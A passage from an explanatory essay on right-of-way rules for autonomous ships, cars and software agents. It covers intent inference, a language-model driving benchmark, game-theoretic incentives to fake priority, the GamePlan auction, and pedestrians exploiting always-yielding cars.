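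The definition limits the dispute because it depends on whether one vessel *can* be observed from the other. Read literally, it applies even if nobody is looking, and visibility in one direction is enough. If an officer on a crewed ship can see an unmanned ship in clear weather, the two are in sight of one another, even if the unmanned ship has only radar. The question remains open when neither ship has anyone on board, and for thermal cameras, which can detect a ship on a dark or hazy night when a human eye would see nothing.

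Suppose an unmanned ship with a thermal camera treats another vessel as in sight, while the other's crew sees only a radar echo and follows Rule 19. If the unmanned ship concludes that it has priority, it holds its course while the other crew takes avoiding action. If it concludes that it must yield, both ships manoeuvre. As long as each obeys the rules it believes apply, they cannot both hold course, because a ship under Rule 19 never has priority. If both manoeuvre, they could still get in each other's way, although Rule 19 reduces this danger by discouraging certain turns, such as a turn to port for a vessel ahead.

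A designer can't count on the same protection if both machines classify each other as in sight but one measures the angle wrongly. Two cameras with different lenses and detection software may place the same ship on different sides of the overtaking line. Settling the legal meaning of "sight" would determine which rule applies, but the makers would still have to show that their systems detect that rule's trigger in the same situations.

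## Why not infer the other agent's intention and act on that?

Most right-of-way triggers in maritime, aviation and road law depend on where agents are and how they move. But an agent at a crossing most needs to know whether the other will yield. Intent inference addresses this directly by estimating the other agent's internal state from its observed behaviour. If the estimates were good enough, agents might not need a right-of-way rule. Each could go when it was confident that the other would yield, and wait otherwise.

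### What braking reveals

Suppose two cars meet in the crossing game and neither follows a right-of-way rule. From the first car's view, the other is either yielding (it will wait) or committed (it will go). As section 1 showed, going is the better choice only if the chance that the other car waits is above 5/6, or about 83%. The first car doesn't know which kind it faces, so it starts by putting that chance at 50%.

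It then sees the other car brake. Suppose yielding cars brake at this point 90% of the time, while committed cars brake 20% of the time, perhaps for a bump in the road. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the other car is yielding:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

This probability is slightly too low for the first car to go, because going would earn it −1.00 on average and waiting would earn it −0.82. A second, independent sighting of braking raises the probability to 0.81 / 0.85, or about 95%. Going then earns 0.48 on average and waiting −0.95, so the car should go.

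The calculation depends on the second sighting being independent of the first. Two looks at the same press of the brake pedal, half a second apart, provide little more information than one, because a driver who is slowing for a bump will be slowing both times.

The inference also depends on how often committed cars brake as a bluff. If they do so 90% of the time, they brake as often as yielding cars, and the probability that the other car will yield stays at 50% however often the first car looks. Seeing the other car brake once justifies going only if committed cars brake less than 18% of the time, and seeing it brake twice only if they do so less than about 40% of the time.

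### Keeping both options open

A car that estimates an 82% chance that the other car is yielding can slow down, stay able to stop, and look again before deciding. There is a 77% chance that the other car will brake again. If it does, the first car goes and scores 0.48 on average. If it doesn't, the probability that it is yielding drops to 36%, and the first car waits and scores −0.36. Looking again therefore scores about 0.29 on average, compared with −0.82 for simply waiting. It is the better choice unless the penalty for the delay exceeds about 1.1 points, which is slightly more than the penalty for a standoff.

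Contingency planning builds this idea into an agent's control software. The planner works out a future for each intention the other agent might have and weights each future by its estimated probability. All the futures must begin with the same moves, so those moves have to suit every intention the planner considers. In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025), the futures may diverge only after a set "branching time", and from then on the plan treats the other agent's intention as known.

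Schweppe and Schmuck tested contingency planning on a wheeled robot that had to reach an area without ever sharing it with a second robot. Without contingency planning, the robot drove straight in and ended up sharing the area when the second robot entered. With it, the robot anticipated the second robot's move, headed for a neighbouring area, and entered the target area soon after the second robot left. In a highway simulation, a conventional controller that planned only a short way ahead pulled out in front of a faster car, while the contingency planner stayed in its lane. These are demonstrations, so they don't establish how often the method fails.

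The planner's main weakness is that it depends on the other agent's intention being clear by the branching time. The plan fails if that agent hides its intention for longer or signals a false one. The planner also switches on some avoidance constraints only when its estimate of the situation passes a threshold, so a wrong estimate could leave a needed constraint off.

### A test of six language models

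In *Self-Driving Negotiator*, Kumar (2026) tested whether language models can work out another road user's intentions from its movements. At the start of each simulated encounter, the software gives the other road user a hidden disposition. The model receives only a text description of positions, speeds and recent motion. Every half second of simulated time, it replies with a manoeuvre and an acceleration. Neither side has a right-of-way rule to follow.

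There are three scenarios. At a T-junction, the other car either drives through or brakes to let the model's car go. At a pedestrian crossing, a person either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short. On a slip road, a car in the main lane either makes room for the model's car to merge or doesn't. The right action depends on the other driver's or pedestrian's hidden disposition, so always going or always stopping cannot succeed every time.

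Kumar scores the outcome in the simulator and ignores the model's explanation. An earlier version of the scoring gave credit for words such as "safe" and "yield", which made it easy to game. As a reference, he wrote a few scripted rules based on the other road user's behaviour. At the junction, for example, the scripted car creeps forward while monitoring the other car. When merging, it slows and merges behind a car that isn't making room.

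The table gives the share of episodes in which each policy completed the manoeuvre without a collision. Each model played 200 episodes per scenario.

| Policy | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
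| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Always proceed | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Scripted rules | 0.89 or 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 or 1.00 |

The best model averaged 0.68, and three of the six averaged less than a policy of always proceeding. In the merge, all six did worse than that policy. Kumar found that the models tended to hesitate or yield too much, and suggests they lacked the script's tactic of slowing down and merging behind.

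The models that did best at the junction tended to do badly with pedestrians. DeepSeek succeeded in 98% of junction episodes but only 17% of pedestrian ones. It ran out of time in 65% of the pedestrian episodes. In the run Kumar illustrates, it braked for a feint, then edged forward without ever clearing the crossing. Stalls and collisions count equally as failures in the success rate, but the crossing game's penalty for a collision is ten times larger. DeepSeek hit the pedestrian in at most about 18% of episodes, compared with 39% for always proceeding, so many designers would prefer its behaviour despite its lower success rate.

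Recognising an intention was not always enough either. At the junction, Mistral chose the manoeuvre that suited the other car's disposition 92% of the time, but it completed only 58% of the episodes.

Kumar first tried to make the task harder by adding random errors to the description of the other car's behaviour. This had no effect on DeepSeek's score, which he attributes to models averaging out the errors over several turns. He then changed what the other car reveals and when. In the late-reveal tier, yielding and committed cars behave identically until the model's car is close. In the bluff tier, a committed car first brakes gently, as if to yield, and stops braking as soon as the model's car acts on that signal.

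In the bluff tier, Qwen's success rate at the junction fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek's from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini's stayed near 1.00. Kumar suggests that Gemini waits for a sign of commitment, such as the other car stopping, rather than reacting to the first touch of the brakes. This fits the worked example, where a second look helps against independent errors but not against a bluff that lasts through both looks.

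Kumar alone wrote the benchmark, including the simulator, the scoring and the scripted rules, so part of the scripts' lead may come from his knowledge of how the simulated road users behave. The models receive everything as text, so the benchmark doesn't test perception. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Kumar gives the scripted rules a success rate at the junction of 0.89 in one place and 1.00 in another, which matters because DeepSeek, Gemini and the larger Llama model beat only the lower figure. For the bluff tier, he doesn't state the number of episodes, and he gives Qwen and DeepSeek starting scores of 0.90, while the main results give 0.83 and 0.98. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The benchmark also doesn't test how two language models would read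 each other, because the other road user is always a script.

### When both agents are guessing

The worked example treated the other car's plan as fixed, but the other car may be watching too, and its plan may depend on what it expects the first car to do. Suppose both cars brake out of caution. If each treats the other's braking as evidence of a fixed plan to yield, then after two sightings each is 95% sure it can go, so both go and crash.

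Joint inference addresses this by having each agent estimate what the other wants and what the other believes about it. Wang, Ren and colleagues developed such a method in *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*. In their simulations, a car is either non-aggressive or aggressive, and an aggressive car gives 1,000 times as much weight to getting across. One car considers every combination of the second car's type and the second car's belief about the first car's type. For each combination, the first car works out the equilibria of the resulting game and the acceleration the second car would probably choose. It then keeps the combinations whose predicted accelerations best match the one it observed.

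In one simulation, a non-aggressive car met an aggressive one and assumed that the other car knew it was non-aggressive. Both cars sped up, braked and sped up again, until the non-aggressive car had to brake hard. When the non-aggressive car used joint inference, it recognised the other's aggressiveness earlier and stopped before the junction.

The wider results were less clear. When both cars were non-aggressive, joint inference assigned an average probability of 73% to the other car's true type, compared with 53% without it (p = 0.034). The difference was not statistically significant in the other three pairings, and joint inference did slightly worse in one of them. If the method had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 13% of the time.

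Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can misread a vehicle's intentions because it misjudges the vehicle's abilities. They simulated a car meeting a heavy vehicle that had a tenth of the car's power to accelerate and brake. The car didn't account for this difference and took the heavy vehicle's slow acceleration as a sign that it was about to brake, so the car sped up and the two collided. The car yielded when it accounted for the heavy vehicle's limits, and would have done so even if it had judged the other driver to be non-aggressive, because the heavy vehicle couldn't stop in time.

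Joint inference has no obvious stopping point. If A's estimate should include B's beliefs about A, it could also include B's beliefs about A's beliefs about B, and each layer adds computation. The method can also go wrong when the other car doesn't make decisions the way the method assumes. For instance, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that telling a truly aggressive car from one pretending to be aggressive would require inferring the other car's policy as well.

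Another approach is to infer the order in which the cars will cross. In *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference*, Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa (2020) had each car simulate many possible futures, group them by who passes before whom, and choose the speed that leaves the least uncertainty about the order. They measure this uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two orders are equally likely and about 0.29 bits when one has a probability of 95%. A car that slows early makes one order much more likely, and the other car can respond to that.

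With two cars, this method produced 95% fewer collisions than a version that reasoned about the cars' exact trajectories, but the cars took longer to cross. Every car in this comparison ran the same software and observed the others perfectly. The shared software therefore solved part of the coordination problem before the cars met, much as a shared right-of-way rule does.

### Combining movement, rules and signals

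Drivers can both read movements and follow rules. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, built a simulation in which they could add priority rules and explicit signals to movement cues and compare the results. Three of the six authors worked at Waymo, a driverless-car company that partly funded the research.

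Their model is based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Each simulated driver predicts how the other car might move, compares its own possible plans, and favours those that get it across safely. It asks the other driver about their intentions when it expects the answer to be informative enough to justify the effort. It keeps its current plan until enough evidence builds up against it.

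The researchers simulated two such drivers approaching a crossing at 10 metres per second, with 50 runs for each of six starting gaps. With movement cues alone, a car that led by at least 5 metres, or half a second, always went first. When the cars started level, nearly half the runs ended in deadlock. Both cars braked, and unless one happened to brake harder, both stopped, because each driver predicted the other might pull out.

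When the cars started level, adding stop signs and a first-come priority rule reduced deadlocks to 20%. Some remained because each driver thought the other was slightly ahead and so had priority, the near-tie problem described in section 2. The rule also caused some deadlocks when one car had a clear lead, though movement cues alone had resolved every such case. The trailing car could brake so late and hard that it was ahead by the time it had nearly stopped, which left both drivers convinced that they had priority.

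Signals worked better. A driver could ask what the other intended, and the other could reply that it would yield. The cars resolved every encounter when they had signals but no priority rule. When they had both, a few runs ended in deadlock, but none with a level start.

But the signals work only if agents send them honestly. Schumann and colleagues programmed one car to signal that it was yielding while it drove on at constant speed. The other car often could not avoid a collision when it had a lead of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 metres. With a larger lead it got across first, and with a smaller one it detected the danger in time to brake.

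The researchers did not compare their model with human data, so its percentages are not estimates of what happens on real roads. The simulated driver updates its explicit estimate of whether the other driver intends to yield only when it receives a signal, not in response to the other car's movements. The researchers warn that linking the estimate to those movements would need care, because a driver who was sure that the other would yield would predict yielding movements and could then mistake those predictions for evidence.

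The simulation also suggests how a rule and inference can support each other. The rule determines who should go first, and a car can use inference to check whether the other car appears to be obeying it. In the model, a rule makes movements that would break it seem less likely, which would change the starting probability in the worked example. If 90% of cars obey a right-of-way rule, a car with priority starts with a 90% chance that the other will yield, which is already enough to go. If it sees the other car brake, the probability rises to about 98%. If the other car doesn't brake, the probability falls to 53%, and the car with priority should wait.

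### Does coordination require mind-reading?

Some researchers doubt that agents should try to infer hidden mental states. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that robotics relies too heavily on theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. He doesn't reject the idea entirely, but he thinks it will limit the social situations that robots can handle.

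Jung objects to the assumption that an action has a fixed meaning that starts in one agent's mind and can be decoded by a detached observer. He draws on conversation analysis, the study of how people make sense of each other's actions turn by turn. On this view, a raised hand has only a potential meaning until someone responds to it. A robot should therefore act partly to see how others respond, and adjust if the response isn't what it predicted.

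Two cars at a crossing can settle who goes first without either inferring what the other wants. One car might roll forward slightly, then continue if the other stays still or stop if the other also rolls forward. Kumar's script for the junction does something similar when it creeps forward. Schumann and colleagues also think that explicit reasoning of the form "if I do this, they will do that" may matter less on the road than researchers have traditionally believed.

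A natural objection is that a car can't know how far it can safely roll forward without some expectation of how the other agent will respond. Jung himself recommends models that predict plausible next actions, and predicting them requires some model of the other agent, even if that model contains no beliefs or desires. The drivers in Schumann and colleagues' simulation avoid nested reasoning, but each still predicts the other's movements throughout the encounter.

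The same reply applies to one of Jung's examples. He cites 2016 driverless-car research by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues as evidence that modelling social dynamics can replace modelling internal states. But Wang and colleagues describe a 2018 paper by the same group as assuming that the other driver's intent is known. If the designers assume an intention, it is still part of the model, even though the car doesn't have to infer it.

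For a right-of-way rule, much of this dispute is about what to call the prediction. "Yielding" and "committed" in the worked example could refer to intentions or to patterns of movement, and the arithmetic would be the same. Jung's more practical point is that agents can work out what is happening by responding to each other. But this takes time, and a car 20 metres from a crossing, travelling at 10 metres per second, gets there in two seconds, which allows only a few responses. His argument also concerns robots that interact with people, who already share habits for greeting each other and clearing up misunderstandings, whereas two programs from different makers may share none.

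### Why acting on behaviour differs from acting on inferred intention

A rule can respond directly to an observation, such as the other agent braking, or use it as evidence of that agent's intention. These two approaches can lead to very different results.

Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 50 km/h, and both are 30 metres from it at the same moment. Under a behavioural rule, a car that is slowing at that point must yield to one that isn't. If both or neither are slowing, the car with the other on its right must yield. Under an intention-based rule, a car must yield unless it estimates a probability above five-sixths that the other intends to yield.

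If both cars are slowing, the behavioural rule sends one car first, but under the intention-based rule the result depends on each maker's data. One maker has found that committed cars brake 20% of the time, so its cars estimate an 82% chance that the other car will yield, and they wait. Another has found that committed cars brake 10% of the time, so its cars estimate a 90% chance and go. Even though all the cars observe the same thing and calculate correctly, two cars from the first maker will both wait, and two from the second will both go and crash.

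A car can also detect whether it is braking, so under the behavioural rule it can work out what the other car must do. Under the intention-based rule, it would also need the other maker's starting probability, braking data and threshold. An investigator could check afterwards from a recording whether a car followed the behavioural rule, but would need access to the software to check whether it followed the intention-based rule. The German duty towards pedestrians who recognisably want to cross falls between the two rules, because it refers to what the pedestrian wants but depends on outward signs.

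A behavioural rule still requires some inference. Its designers have to decide where to put the line and what counts as slowing, and they would probably study how often cars with different approaches end up stopping. But they do this once, in advance, and publish the result, so the agents don't each have to do it during the encounter. The drawback is that the rule can't account for anything its designers left out. A car that slowed for a bump would count as having offered to yield, which would give drivers a reason not to slow down.

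The best behavioural evidence concerns what the other agent can still do. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 7 metres to stop under firm braking, even with no reaction time. If it is 5 metres from the crossing and still at full speed, it will enter the crossing regardless of what its driver intends. Its approach is then a commitment, an observable act after which an agent can no longer easily change its course. A trigger based on commitment is hard to fake, but it comes late, and Wang and colleagues' heavy vehicle example shows that others may misjudge when a vehicle can no longer stop.

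Acting on an inferred intention can be good enough when mistakes do little harm. In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others*, Sakamoto and Takeuchi (2026) had a virtual robot estimate from people's movements whether they wanted contact with it, then adjust its own desire for contact towards that estimate. Robots that adjusted slowly got in the way of people trying to walk past, while those that adjusted faster didn't. A wrong guess only made a person walk a few extra steps.

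Software agents have no stopping distance, and a program can withdraw a request so easily that the request alone isn't a commitment. Other programs could rely on a request for a file more safely if a shared system locked the file as soon as it accepted the request.

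## What happens when agents try to win priority?

A right-of-way rule can change the behaviour it uses to assign priority. Drivers have a reason to hurry if the first car to arrive goes first, and programs have a reason to call their requests urgent if urgent requests are handled first. Section 2 compared triggers by how hard they are to fake, but an agent deciding whether to fake one will weigh that difficulty against what it would gain.

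### The arrival race

Suppose two cars approach a crossing where the first to arrive has priority. Going first is worth 1 and yielding is worth 0. If both drive normally, they arrive at the same time and a fair tie-break decides who goes first, so each averages 0.5. Either car can also race, which lowers its payoff by c because of fuel, wear and risk. If only one car races, it always arrives first, but if both race, they tie again.

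| | B drives normally | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A drives normally | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 − c |
| A races | 1 − c, 0 | 0.5 − c, 0.5 − c |

Racing raises A's chance of going first from 50% to 100% if B drives normally, and from 0% to 50% if B races. Either way, A gains 0.5 before subtracting c, so racing is worthwhile whenever c is below 0.5. B faces the same choice, so in that case both race and each gets an average of 0.5 − c. At c = 0.3, each car's average falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although neither goes first more often than before. If c is above 0.5, neither car races and both still average 0.5.

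A deterrent too weak to stop racing makes things worse. If a road authority raises the cost of racing from 0.3 to 0.45, both cars still race, and each now averages only 0.05. The authority has to raise the cost above 0.5 for the deterrent to help. For the same reason, racing does little harm when its cost is very low. At c = 0.05, each car still averages 0.45.

The loss can be total if cars can choose how hard to race. Suppose priority is worth 1 to each car, whichever car spends more on speed goes first, and B picks its spending at random, evenly between 0 and 1. If A spends x, it wins with probability x, so its average gain is x − x, which is zero whatever x is. The same holds for B if A picks its spending the same way, so this is an equilibrium. Together the cars spend an average of 1, the full value of priority.

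Designers should choose a trigger so that an agent loses more than it gains by faking it. The gain is the value of going first multiplied by how much faking raises the chance of going first. The car in section 1 that valued priority at 9 gains 4.5 by racing, so a loss that deters ordinary cars may not deter an urgent one.

Side of approach passes this test easily, since changing it would take a detour of several minutes to save a few seconds. Order of arrival is weaker, but a designer can strengthen it by widening what counts as a tie. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 200 metres in 14.4 seconds. It can gain half a second by driving at 52 km/h, but needs 58 km/h to gain two. If arrivals within two seconds of each other count as a tie, and the car on the right then goes first, speeding up slightly doesn't help unless the car was already near the edge of the two-second window.

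Only consequences that fall on the racing agent deter it from racing. A speeding car endangers people on the pavement, but that risk doesn't affect its decision to speed unless a law or an insurer penalizes it. Racing also spreads more easily among machines, because a human driver has to make the effort at each crossing, while a manufacturer can program the tactic once and use it across a whole fleet. And programs can send requests with so little effort that even a tiny advantage from an extra request will lead them to send many.

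### Yielding to whoever looks committed

It is sensible to yield to a car that can no longer stop, but this also makes it valuable to be that car.

Suppose each car can either commit to going before it reaches the crossing or stay flexible. A flexible car yields to a committed one, and two flexible cars follow a fair right-of-way rule that gives each an average payoff of 0.5. If both commit, they crash. In one equilibrium, each car commits one time in 21. The average payoff is then 0.48, a modest loss from 0.5, and about 0.2% of encounters end in a crash.

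The game also has a lopsided equilibrium in which A always commits and B always stays flexible. A gets 1 every time and B gets 0, but B can't do better, because committing too would earn it −10. So a manufacturer whose cars have a reputation for never backing down would win every encounter with a cautious fleet. But if a second manufacturer adopts the same strategy, every encounter between the two fleets ends in a crash.

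Section 3's behavioural rule, under which a slowing car yields to one that isn't slowing, is open to the same tactic. Faking has an added benefit here, since holding speed also gets a car to the crossing sooner. Both cars would learn not to slow before the measuring point, and the right-hand rule would then determine which one yields. But each car would be doing 50 km/h at 30 metres from the crossing and would need about 28 metres to stop, so the one that had to yield would have only about two metres to spare.

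An agent can also look committed while it is still able to stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can stop in about 7 metres if it brakes firmly, but an observer that assumes gentler braking, at 3 metres per second squared, will think it needs 17 metres. Between 17 and 7 metres from the crossing, the car can therefore gain priority by appearing committed when it could still stop. Kumar's bluffing cars, which braked gently and then drove on, exploited a similar gap in the other direction. A rule that makes agents yield to committed ones is therefore less vulnerable to feints if it assumes the hardest braking the vehicle is capable of, although it then triggers even later.

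### GamePlan, an auction that ranks drivers by style

Some researchers have proposed giving way to aggressive drivers. In *GamePlan*, Chandra and Manocha (2021) designed a method for crossings, roundabouts and merges without signals, communication or right-of-way rules. The method scores each driver's aggressiveness over five seconds of observed traffic, based on signs such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. Drivers then go in order of score, from most to least aggressive.

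Chandra and Manocha reason that aggressive drivers will push ahead whatever order they are assigned, so the safest order is the one those drivers would have forced anyway. This is a plausible prediction about people whose habits are fixed. But Chandra and Manocha also claim that no driver can gain by misrepresenting itself. They base this claim on the type of auction that search engines use to sell advertising positions.

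Suppose two cars bid in GamePlan's auction, car A with a style score of 3 and car B with a score of 2. The first car to go will be through in 2 seconds and the second in 4. GamePlan counts the reward for finishing in t seconds as 1/t, so the turns are worth 0.5 and 0.25, and it multiplies these by a driver's score to get each turn's value to that driver. A bids 3 and B bids 2, so A goes first. A's turn is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A pays the amount that B loses by going second instead of first, which is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, and is left with 1. B pays nothing and gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

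If B instead bids 4 to get in front, its turn is worth 2 × 0.5, or 1, but it has to pay 3 × 0.25, or 0.75, for pushing A back. It ends up with 0.25, half of what it got by bidding honestly. A also does worse if it bids below B, ending up with 0.75 instead of 1. Economists call such an auction incentive compatible, meaning that each bidder does best to bid what the prize is worth to it.

The result depends on the payment, and nobody collects one in GamePlan. Chandra and Manocha reinterpret the payment as "a notion of risk" that comes with moving on an early turn. But the formula bases this risk on the scores of the drivers behind, and it is hard to see why a car would face it when the others have agreed to let it pass. Without the payment, B gets 1 by posing as the more aggressive driver and 0.5 by driving normally.

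The claim also has a circular step. An honest bid is one that matches the bidder's true value, but Chandra and Manocha use a driver's style score as both its bid and its true value. If B starts weaving through traffic, its bid and its supposed true value both rise, so by definition it hasn't misrepresented anything. To the worry that cautious drivers will start to act aggressively, they reply that the risk penalty would outweigh the time saved, but this again relies on a payment that nobody makes.

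So the claim does not hold if agents can choose their style. A machine's maker can change its driving style with a software update, and five seconds of aggressive driving has little downside. The cars then compete for priority as they did in the arrival race. If the disadvantage of driving aggressively is less than half the value of going first, both cars will do it. The order in which they go will be no better than before, and both will drive worse.

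Chandra and Manocha's simulations don't test this, because they programmed each driver to stay either aggressive or conservative. They compared GamePlan with three other ways of choosing the order at a four-way crossing with several lanes. The table gives the collision rates when each driver had a 20% or a 50% chance of being aggressive.

| Who goes first | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
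| Most aggressive (GamePlan) | 0.33% | 0.79% |
| Highest cash bid | 2.48% | 8.29% |
| First to arrive | 7.18% | 15.87% |
| Random order | 14.79% | 37.77% |

The differences are large, but they come mostly from the assumption that an impatient driver with a late turn may go early. GamePlan never gives impatient drivers a late turn. Still, a rule for mixed traffic that sets a fair order is dangerous if some agents won't follow it.

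Chandra and Manocha also tried GamePlan with three human drivers. When the drivers used it, an aggressive driver passed first and a conservative one yielded. Without it, the same aggressive driver met a neutral one, and both stopped and lost eight seconds. Since the second driver was different each time, the delay could have come from the pairing rather than the lack of GamePlan.

A designer might try to make driving style harder to fake by measuring it over a month instead of five seconds. A driver would then have to be aggressive for a month to benefit, which is much harder, but anyone who still found it worthwhile would drive aggressively everywhere. When agents compete on a trigger, they produce more of whatever it measures, so a designer should also ask whether other road users would want more of that behaviour.

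### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

The opposite policy, always giving way, can be exploited in a different way. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) uses game theory to model pedestrians and cars at a crosswalk. He argues that on most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and can't rule out a drunk or distracted driver. If the car drives itself and always stops, pedestrians no longer have that doubt and can cross without waiting.

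Even slight doubt about whether a car will yield can be enough to keep a pedestrian on the kerb. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian gains 1 by walking, loses 1 by waiting and loses vastly more in a crash. The pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car will yield is above 99.8%. The pedestrian should therefore wait for a human driver who stops 99 times in 100, but can step out in front of a car that always stops.

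Millard-Ball expects cyclists to exploit such cars as well, and the cars to exploit each other by cutting in front, since the one behind will brake. He thinks automated cars might be so slow in dense cities that people would walk or cycle instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes his description of the passenger's experience, "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Planners could respond by fencing off the road or by giving more streets to pedestrians.

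When the car always yields to the pedestrian, one party goes, the other waits, and nobody is hurt, so the pair still gets the full total of 1 in a single crossing game. But the car's passengers always get the 0. Always yielding also gives up liveness for safety, because the car may never move if pedestrians keep coming. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Şahin and colleagues think the argument leaves out social rules. In their virtual-reality experiment, 36 people delivered pizzas in a simulated city and could earn a small reward by jaywalking through a gap in the traffic. They jaywalked more often in front of automated cars, largely because the risk was lower rather than because no human was driving. Formal traffic rules and signs of enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of car.

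Exploitation can damage a convention for everyone. If human drivers regularly ignored the priority-to-the-right rule when they met an automated car, other drivers would begin to doubt that anyone still followed it, and people would have to negotiate each crossing. The exploiter gains a few seconds but makes crossings harder for drivers who never met the automated car.

Another response is to make the car's yielding less certain. A blog post, *Some places have driving so chaotic that robots face a challenge*, suggests that in cities where the problem is severe, an automated car might very rarely allow a gentle collision with a driver who cuts in illegally. In the comments, the author suggests doing so one time in 200. At that rate, cutting in would stop being worthwhile only if the collision were more than 199 times as bad for the driver as going first was good. A commenter objects that deliberately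 causing an avoidable crash is illegal and could hurt passengers, while losing a turn at a four-way stop delays the car by only about three seconds. The commenter would have the car edge forward to assert its turn. The author replies that this works only until drivers learn that the car will always pull back.

A model called Sequential Chicken treats the threat more systematically. Two agents approach the same point in small steps, and at each step both choose to go fast or slow. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but a small chance always remains that neither will. Soni and Fox (2026) put this model into a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and had 27 people cross in front of it 20 times each, placing one foot on every floor tile so that they walked slowly too. A passenger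 held a switch that cut the power when released.

Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle 43%. These figures are little evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds, whereas the vehicle was set to treat it as equivalent to losing 100. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as contact. If so, a vehicle could deter people by coming near them, without threatening injury.

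The emergency switch produced the result most relevant to Millard-Ball's argument. The passenger had to use it three times, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing it. All three pedestrians said they would have been less aggressive without it. Three people in a laboratory is very little evidence, but they behaved as his model predicts once they trusted that something would stop the vehicle.

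Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia in which respondents were more willing to take risks crossing in front of automated cars than human-driven ones. These were stated intentions, though, and Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which people sometimes hesitated more in front of automated cars. They also cite a study in which road users deliberately obstructed cars that appeared to have no driver, sometimes by stepping in front of them.

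Today's automated cars don't always stop either. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in one week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, and one resident had heard from a friend about a car that rolled through a stop. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 100 million miles, so a more assertive car isn't necessarily dangerous by human standards.

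These reports suggest that makers can move away from unconditional yielding before pedestrians take over the streets, though they don't measure how often people exploit cautious cars. But if a car that predicts whether someone will cross drives past people who hesitate and stops for people who stride out, pedestrians will learn to stride out, including those who used to check first.

Programs would probably exploit a cautious agent more readily than pedestrians do, because a program that loses little from a clash can test other agents thousands of times to learn which ones give way.

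### When need is hidden

An arbitrary rule loses value when some agents need to go first more than others, as with the urgent car in section 1. Suppose going first is worth either 1 or 3 to each agent, with equal chance, and only that agent knows which. If the agent with the greater need always went first, the value would be 1 when both needs are low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 3 otherwise, for an average of 2.5 per encounter. A coin toss averages 2, so knowing the agents' needs would add 0.5 per encounter.

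Asking agents how much they need priority doesn't work if they lose nothing by exaggerating. Suppose half the agents have a need of 1 and half a need of 3, the higher claim wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If everyone is honest, an agent with a need of 1 wins half of its encounters with other low-need agents and none of the rest, or a quarter overall. If it claims 3 while the others stay honest, it wins all of its encounters with low-need agents and half of the rest, or three quarters overall. Every agent therefore claims 3, all encounters are ties, and the average need of the winner drops back to 2. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) write in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* that, in theory, such a system amounts to random allocation.

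Taking strict turns doesn't capture the extra value either, since an agent's turn comes round whether or not it is in a hurry.

A trigger can sort agents by need if they must give something up to use it, but what they give up outweighs the benefit. In the arrival race, racing raises an agent's chance of going first by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to a low-need agent and 1.5 to a high-need one. If an agent must give up more than 0.5 but less than 1.5 to race, only high-need agents race, and they go ahead of low-need agents, as they should. On average, one agent in each pair races, so the pair gets 2.5 minus what one agent gives up to race. Since that amount is more than 0.5, the pair ends up with less than the 2 it would get from a coin toss.

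A payment avoids this waste because someone else receives it. The standard design is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent with a need of 1 bids 3. Against a bid of 1, it wins and pays 1, so it gains nothing. Against a bid of 3, it wins half the time and pays 3 for something worth 1, so it loses 1 on average. Bidding 1 would have left it at 0 in both cases. An agent with a need of 3 has no reason to bid low, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

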